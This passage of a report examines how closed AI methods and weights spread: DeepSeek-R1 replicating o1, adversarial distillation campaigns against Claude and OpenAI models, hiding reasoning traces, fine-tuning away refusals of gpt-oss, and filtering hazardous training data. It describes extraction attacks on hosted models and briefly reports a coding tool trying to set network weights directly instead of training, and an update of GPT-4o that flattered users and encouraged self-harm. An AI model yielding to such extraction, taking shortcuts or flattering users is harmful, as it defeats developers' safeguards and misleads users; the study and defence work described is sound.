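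Open releases are also incomplete. Mozilla examined 16 notable ones and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Fully open models exist, including a public Swiss one that Mozilla describes, but they aren't competing for the top places.

Cottier also gave a 70% chance that, for the next five years, at least one developer would be able to match the best models within a year and would want to spread them. His prediction has held so far. Withholding a model can prompt someone else to build and release one. Cottier saw EleutherAI, Meta and the BLOOM project as reacting to others' secrecy, and Zhang and colleagues complained that restricted access was holding back work on bias and toxicity.

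### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, but it did not publish the detailed training method or the weights, and it hid the raw reasoning traces from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with public weights and a detailed account of its training.

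Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a base model the company already had and gave it problems with checkable answers. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program checked whether the final result was correct, by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code against tests, and whether the answer had the right format. Each answer then received a score relative to the others in its group:

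advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without anyone showing the model how to reason.

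This version mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make the final R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand conversational examples, more reinforcement learning, and about 800,000 more training examples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems that an earlier version had solved correctly. It published the formulas, many of the settings, counts of the examples by subject, and a few samples, but not the training set itself. Anyone repeating the work must therefore find their own problems and generate their own solutions, though they can use R1's weights to do it.

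The delay was short because DeepSeek was already close. It had trained a base model with 671 billion weights on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues concluded that such a model already has the potential for complex reasoning, and that it still needs hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough computing power. A company in that position needed little more than the idea, which OpenAI had revealed when it released o1.

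Imitation may partly explain the speed. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. They said they had not deliberately added such text in the final phase of pretraining. A rival that catches up quickly may also have used distillation from a competitor's outputs.

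Once R1 was public, withholding o1's weights did little to keep reasoning models from people who might misuse them. DeepSeek itself warned that users could get around R1's safeguards, that anyone could remove them by fine-tuning the model, and that its better reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable.

### How far behind open models are now

The table sets the main attempts side by side.

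| Original | Rebuild | Delay | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Leahy's model | About 4 months | Up to €800, plus lent chips | Much worse |
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 | 6 months | About $50,000 of computing | Similar on most tests |
| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | Under 2 years | 96 chips | A ninth of the size |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | 23 months | About $2 million for the final run | Roughly equal on 10 of 16 tasks |
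| GPT-3 | BLOOM | About 2 years | About $3 million with experiments | Similar size, multilingual |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 months | Further training of an existing model | Equal to the first o1 on a combined index |

The comparison in the last row is based on figures from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each major open-weight model, he counted how many days before its weights became public a publicly available closed model had first scored as high on a combined index of tests. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 130 days, starting from the day o1 first went on sale.

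The most recent gaps are 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. The gap was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. These five releases show no steady trend. Measuring the gap on release day understates how far open models lag, because the gap grows until the next release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, and its gap had grown to 93 days.

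In September, Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. The length of tasks closed models can complete has doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. The length for open models has doubled every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if that continued. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of about four months using its own index.

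The size of the gap depends on the kind of work. Mozilla found that an open model, Kimi K3, led on building web pages, while Claude Fable 5 had a wide lead on professional tasks that experts graded.

The lag of about four months reflects everything that separates the two developers, including their money, chips, staff and choice of what to work on, so it can't be attributed to secrecy alone. Isolating the effect of secrecy would require knowing how quickly rivals would have caught up if the leader had published its method, which nobody can observe. DeepSeek might have needed four weeks with o1's full training method, or almost as long as it took without it.

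OpenAI published far more about GPT-3 than about o1, yet Meta took nearly two years to match GPT-3, while DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months. The reason is probably the difference in cost. Matching GPT-3 required an enormous training run that few organisations could pay for in 2020, whereas DeepSeek could match o1 by adding a comparatively short training stage to a model it already had.

The lag is also an imperfect measure of what each group can do. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is longer. But a rival may also have an equally good model that it hasn't released, as several groups did with GPT-2. The release date of the public weights is what matters to someone who wants to misuse a model, but it can be badly misleading for a government worried about a rival lab.

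### AI agents that fill in the gaps

Much of the work in the early rebuilds went into guessing missing details and getting code to run, and AI agents can now do some of both. Falck, Sabri and colleagues tested how well agents do this in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026). They took 100 well-known papers in machine learning and AI for science, blacked out individual graphs of results, and asked an agent to rerun the experiment behind each graph, which gave 310 tasks. The agent had the rest of the paper, internet access, one hour, and a seventh of one Nvidia H200 chip. If the experiment was too large, the agent had to design a faithful smaller version.

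They also trained their own agent, Faraday, on 242 of the tasks. Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion weights, that plans the work and hands much of the programming to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They trained it with a modified version of the algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, which shows how easily others can reuse a published method.

Another AI model graded each attempt, partly on whether the experiment carried out the method in the paper. Faraday beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the science tasks, which were new to it. On the science tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. The grades are a rough guide, since the AI grader's rankings agreed weakly with those of human experts on a set of disputed cases. But the experts did not agree closely with each other either.

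In one task, Faraday had to reproduce a 2002 result in which a small network learned to produce a regular rhythm. Training failed at first, and the coding tool tried to set the network's weights directly instead. Faraday stopped it and found training settings that worked. Leahy had lacked this skill in 2019.

Agents like this probably shorten the time a lab is protected by leaving a few details out of a published result. Of the items in Cottier's table, they would probably most reduce the two months that EleutherAI lost because it lacked code, since that was mostly labour. They save less of the computing cost, because finding good settings still means running experiments. The agents that Falck and colleagues tested are also no longer the best available; by December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index.

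Frontier models are much harder to rebuild than anything in the test. All the agents did worse on newer papers, and among the machine-learning topics they did worst on language models. Falck and colleagues suspect that newer papers are harder because agents have seen less discussion of them and their experiments are harder to scale down. Faraday beat Claude on five of eight experiments in a small trial with more resources, where each experiment should need less than eight hours on eight large chips. By comparison, Meta needed 992 chips for two months to rebuild GPT-3.

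Techniques that need little compute are easier for agents to reproduce. A fine-tuning method that runs on a few chips is close in scale to these tasks, and an agent could help someone with little training in machine learning apply it to an open-weight model. Leaving the settings out of such a paper used to stop people who could not work them out themselves, but it will stop fewer of them as agents improve.

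If a report omits the method altogether, the agent has nothing to complete. It would have to invent a method that produces the published scores, which is original research. Falck and colleagues began to test this by changing the dataset or the claim in 20 tasks, so that no paper contained the answer. Their grader rated Faraday above GPT-5.5 on 19 of them, though they had not validated the grader on tasks of that kind.

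## How withheld methods and weights get out

The groups that rebuilt GPT-2 and GPT-3 worked mainly from what OpenAI had published. Rivals can also try to obtain what a developer has withheld by training on its model's answers, getting secrets from its engineers, or stealing its files. What they gain depends on which of these they do.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When someone distills another company's model without permission, developers call it adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, covers this practice in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

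The student's developer first sends the teacher a large number of prompts. By choosing what to ask and how often, it can target particular skills, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out. It stores the answers, usually discards the bad ones, and trains the student to predict the rest one token at a time. At each position the student gives every possible next token a probability, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

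loss = −log(probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote)

If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3, and it falls to 0.22 if training raises that probability to 80%. After training on enough examples, the student also answers new prompts much as the teacher would.

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers picks up some of its skills and habits, but the student's developer learns little about how the other company built the teacher. The answers don't contain the teacher's architecture, training settings, reward design or training data. A rival that depends on distillation therefore has to repeat the process for each new model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new model during a campaign it attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly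 half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

A rival can also use another developer's model to grade answers or generate practice tasks instead of designing its own method for either, without learning how that developer did the same job. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that some campaigns had generated tens of thousands of practice tasks.

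Distillation doesn't pass on all of a teacher model's traits to the student. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained an American open-weight model on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a heavily censored Chinese model. They measured censorship with 76 pairs of questions, one sensitive in China and the other similar but harmless. The teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher on the sensitive questions than on the harmless ones. The student became better at financial reasoning but was no more censored than before.

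A teacher model's refusals of dangerous requests could be lost in the same way if the rival's prompts never involve such requests. Developers fear this outcome, but the test covered only one subject, and the company that ran it was promoting its own finance model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safety measures.

### The campaigns of 2026

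Anthropic's report, published in February, accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
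| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

OpenAI and Google reported distillation attempts in the same month. OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Lawfare noted that Google's example, which involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, was much smaller than Anthropic's.

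The US government then took up the accusation. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described "industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had obtained billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

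Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. The operators manipulated the model through ordinary requests, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database, so the campaign exposed reasoning traces but not the weights or training method. OpenAI first saw the activity on 1 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it shut the campaign down.

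OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot. If that is right, the campaign can't have contributed much to Kimi K3, because Moonshot released that model about a week before the activity peaked. The traces would have been more useful for a later model.

### How far to trust the accusations

Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose models were targeted, and they want the government to act on it. Anthropic argued in its report that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls. OpenAI has backed tighter export controls and a law to sanction foreign distillers.

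Their counts of accounts and requests are probably the most reliable part, because a company can see its own traffic. But it can count only the activity it detects, and a request that fits a suspicious pattern may have failed or come from someone else. OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity it saw in July was connected.

Anthropic gave more evidence than OpenAI about who was responsible. Anthropic said it had matched internet addresses and account data, traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and found that data from the Moonshot accounts fitted the public profiles of senior staff. It also said the timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted that company's public product plans. Outsiders can check those plans, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. OpenAI gave no evidence for naming Moonshot and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security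 reasons.

The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that outside researchers, who have less at stake than the American labs, published work suggesting that Moonshot may have found a way to take reasoning from American models. Just Security reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft was not a neutral source, because it was a major investor in OpenAI.

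There is little on record from the accused companies. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment on the September report, but its article includes no reply. The limited denial in DeepSeek's R1 paper doesn't cover the later traffic that Anthropic reported.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see how a rival trained its model, so how much the copying helped is hardest to establish. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the three US agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The quantities suggest this can be true of only part of the process. Ten billion tokens of copied answers would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain R1's base model. Refinement needs far less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in the later training of R1, and the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax are about 16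 times that number, so distillation on that scale could supply most of a refinement set.

Copying a large set of answers from a better model may still help a rival less than the size of the set suggests. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on its own answers did as well in finance as one trained on the stronger Chinese model's answers. A rival that copies a better model might therefore have made some of the same progress without copying. So the accusations don't show how much copying has helped open models stay close behind closed ones.

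### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are especially useful for distillation because they contain steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI shows users only a summary of them. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November 2026, describes an experiment on how well this protects against distillation.

OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on output from a teacher model of the GPT-6 Astra class, which was working on programming and defensive cybersecurity. It trained the first copy on the summaries users can see and the second on the full traces, then gave both a little reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*, gives their scores on two cybersecurity tests. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers.

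| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores are for the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens. With only about 16,000 tokens, the order reversed on ExploitBench for the students that had undergone reinforcement learning. The one trained on summaries scored 18.0%, and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%, possibly because it had learned to reason at too great a length to finish within the limit.

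So full traces make better training material, at least when the student has room to use what it has learned. But the student trained only on summaries still ended with 73% of the full-trace student's score on one test and 80% on the other. Each student's score partly reflects its own ability and the reinforcement learning, so these percentages exaggerate what the summaries taught. OpenAI tested only one student model and one training procedure, and plans to vary both. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) also found that hiding reasoning traces protects a model only partly.

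The experiment matters for misuse as well as competition. The teacher was doing permitted, defensive work, yet training on its full traces made the student better at exploiting flaws. A rival that copies a model for its programming skill may also pick up this ability, without the teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Few criminals could run such a campaign and train a large model on the results, but several of the accused companies publish their weights, so anything they copy becomes available to everyone who can download and run the model.

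Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in July that technology could help solve the problem of distillation. The company now trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, screens requests and answers, and closes groups of linked accounts. It closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

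OpenAI tested these defences with six AI models that played the attacker and changed tactics as they went. Their success rate at extracting reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its launch safeguards in September to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra in November. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. At a 0.2% success rate, 100,000 attempts would still yield about 200 traces. The model and the safeguards both changed between the tests, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Human attackers may also do better than OpenAI's automated ones.

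### Who else loses sight of the reasoning

Hiding reasoning from rivals also hides it from customers and outside researchers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to supervise AI agents. In his experience, the first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears in its reasoning, and without it a faulty process can run longer before anyone stops it. A summary may be enough to follow what an agent is doing, but outsiders cannot check whether the summary left something out.

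OpenAI's new usage policy, which took effect on the day of its report, explicitly bans attempts to extract protected reasoning. According to 日本時事新聞, the ban applies even to people who don't train a model themselves. If so, a safety researcher who extracted reasoning traces only to study them would also break the rules.

The defences also make the service worse for some customers. If a developer's software shortens or edits earlier parts of a conversation, newer OpenAI models discard the reasoning that followed. The model then has to reason again, which adds cost and delay and can lower the quality of the answer.

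Anthropic introduced its own measures in October and reported that they had cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its platform by between 90% and more than 99%. The measures wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but that could still mean up to 1,000 errors per million requests, and Anthropic charges for the requests it blocks. OpenAI's report included no error rate. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that companies must weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

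### Staff and documents

Distillation reveals little about a training method, but the people who developed the method can explain it. DeepSeek's formula for scoring answers in R1's training fits on one line. Limits on file transfers can't stop someone from memorizing a formula that short and passing it on.

The clearest court case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential material on AI technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's AI chip technology, and he wanted them for a start-up in China (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)).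 This report treats such engineering know-how as part of the training method.

This evidence is stronger than a company's report because the defence could challenge it during an 11-day trial. But the verdict doesn't establish that the documents helped anyone train a better model, because economic espionage requires only that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

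In a more recent case, still unproven, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November. Hiding a recorder would be a reasonable way to learn a company's plans and methods, though a poor way to steal its weights.

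Much of what companies lose through departing employees involves no crime. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law bars departing employees from taking documents or using specific secrets, but they keep their general skill and their sense of which ideas failed. Knowing what failed saves a new employer expensive experiments, and a court would struggle to separate that knowledge from ordinary experience.

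### Stealing the weights

Weights are harder to steal because the files are very large. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. If a company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take about two weeks, giving its security staff much longer to notice. But the servers that produce customers' answers must hold the weights, so the limit has to leave enough bandwidth for those answers.

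RAND's study of weight security counted 38 ways to steal model weights, from bribing an employee to compromising a supplier. It defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and the fifth the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access.

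Weights can leak without a break-in, as they did in the best-known case. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them, as it had done with OPT-175B. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 130 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary hard drive. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them.

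Meta had already published a paper on how it trained LLaMA, so the leak of the weights exposed the one component Meta had tried to control. Rivals probably gained little because they could already work from the paper, but people who could not afford to train such a model could now run and alter LLaMA without Meta's permission.

To keep approved users from passing the weights on, a developer can let researchers examine the model's internal workings on its own servers. The developer then has to build and pay for that service, and it can see what the researchers are testing.

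## Experiments on released weights and filtered training data

A developer cannot recall published weights, so it needs to know before release what people could do with the model by altering it. OpenAI tested this before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Other groups have tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes weights safer to release.

### Why a downloaded model escapes its safeguards

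A company that hosts a model can screen requests and answers, close suspicious accounts and replace a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from a single site and which OpenAI could not have recalled.

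People who download a model run it without these defences unless they install their own. The only safeguard inside the weights is the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. That training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its knowledge in place, so further training can reverse it. Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Other users remove the refusals on purpose, and thousands of models altered this way are already public.

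A developer therefore learns little about the risk of releasing weights by counting how often the untouched model refuses.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They were simulating an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

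Further training brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without lowering its general ability. For biology, the team also trained it to answer specialist questions and use a web browser. They compared the resulting model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most help an attacker could already get by tricking a hosted model.

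| Biology test | What it covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
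| TroubleshootingBench | Failed experiments, from unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |

The fine-tuned model beat the human experts' score of about 20% on the long-answer test but was far worse than experts at finding faults in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average across those four, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

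In cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. Training raised the score on these only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints.

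Fine-tuning helped less in cybersecurity because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks and browsing helped with only 4% of them. Most failures came from general weaknesses in working alone, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too early.

Developers have since reduced those weaknesses in open models. In 2026 the British and American government AI testing bodies had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, according to NIST, the American standards agency, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. The two sets of simulated networks differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but the finding that open weights add little in cybersecurity reflects open models as they were in 2025.

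### How the test informed the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before publishing the weights. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss stayed below that level in both biology and cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model would add little risk, and OpenAI counted their results among its reasons for releasing it.

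OpenAI had an interest in this answer, but the comparison probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, because the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss and left the other open models as they were. However, the experiments may have understated the absolute risk. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the cybersecurity examples included no real, previously unknown flaws. Most of the biology tests also asked harmless questions about skills an attacker would need, so they were only an indirect measure of the ability to carry out an attack.

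The answer to the second question also depends on when a developer asks it. Like Bengio and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues warned that small marginal risks can add up over successive releases, so they wanted developers to judge absolute risk as well. They thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

Publishing the study could itself help attackers. OpenAI described the fine-tuning only in general terms and kept the altered weights private. Other developers with their own training software and data can repeat this kind of test from that description, but many attackers lack those resources.

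### Removing biology from the training data

If refusal training is easy to undo, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed in how much biology text the team had removed from their training data.

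Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on topics related to biological threats. About 91% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the flagged documents and decides which are really about the unwanted topics. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

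For the main body of training text, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the total, because they preferred losing some harmless biology to letting dangerous material through. Their strictest version did the same in the final phase of training, when developers add more high-quality and specialist text. A milder version used the classifier in that phase and removed about half as much.

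O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on common sense, reading comprehension and other subjects did not noticeably fall.

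The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics, but the models remained resistant. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of the strongest, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a harmful topic comes up. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

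### How much protection the filter gives

The attack took only 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so a determined person could run it for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be the greater obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need.

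The experiment also gave the filter an advantage, because the team built the blocklist from the same collection of documents that it used for the attack, and that collection covers the topics of the test. A commercial developer worried about biological weapons in general wouldn't have such a precise list of what the model should not know.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a scientific abstract containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This weakness matters most for agents that search the web. The team replies that a person who can find the right document needs the model less. That is true if the person only wants to look up a fact, but less true if they need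 to work out what to do with it.

The models were also small and weak by the standards of 2025. The team stopped training them once the unfiltered version answered half of the standard WMDP questions. The tests covered only factual knowledge, and filtering seems to work less well on behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise technical facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost any text.

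OpenAI had much less success with gpt-oss. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this cut. Once neither model refused requests, they performed about equally well in biology.

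The two results are compatible. Important facts appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of them probably still learns most of the facts, whereas O'Brien's team removed every document its blocklist flagged. But gpt-oss is far larger than the models O'Brien's team trained, and it was compared with o4-mini, a separately designed model, whereas O'Brien's team changed only the data. Outsiders cannot tell which difference mattered, because developers often leave out of their model cards how much data they filtered.

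### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried filtering the training data of a model near the frontier. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, mostly reinforcement learning. The model's ability to break into software grew with that training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general data used midway through training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. The company removed this material and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

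Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
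| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But this erased only about a sixth of the 57 points that the extra training had added to Kimi K3's score, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Biology may be easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns. A model can write good software without knowing how a virus spreads between mammals, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Moonshot also made its cuts late, starting from Kimi K3, which had already learned from whatever security material was in its original training data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training.

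Moonshot said it did not want open weights to extend the limits of AI hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open weights help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier points out that outsiders could not check the comparison with closed models, because it rested on an internal test.

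The scores also cover only the model as Moonshot trained it, not how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning, which OpenAI examined for gpt-oss. The model's refusals may not be much of a barrier either, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks when the British and American testers asked it to.

### Whether to publish the filter

Moonshot's table gives a strong reason to share filters. Someone who wants to break into software can ignore Kimi K3.1 Pro and download DeepSeek's model, which scored almost five points higher on the same test. Filtering by one developer protects little if another publishes a comparable unfiltered model, so a filter is much more useful if other developers copy it. The method in *Deep Ignorance* takes few resources to copy, and the team detected no loss of general ability in the models, so rivals have little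 reason not to use it.

Publishing a filter gives away little of commercial value, because a developer can describe what the filter removed and keep the rest of its data recipe private. Outside researchers could then look for harmless subjects that the filter cuts by mistake and work out why one filter succeeded where another failed. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

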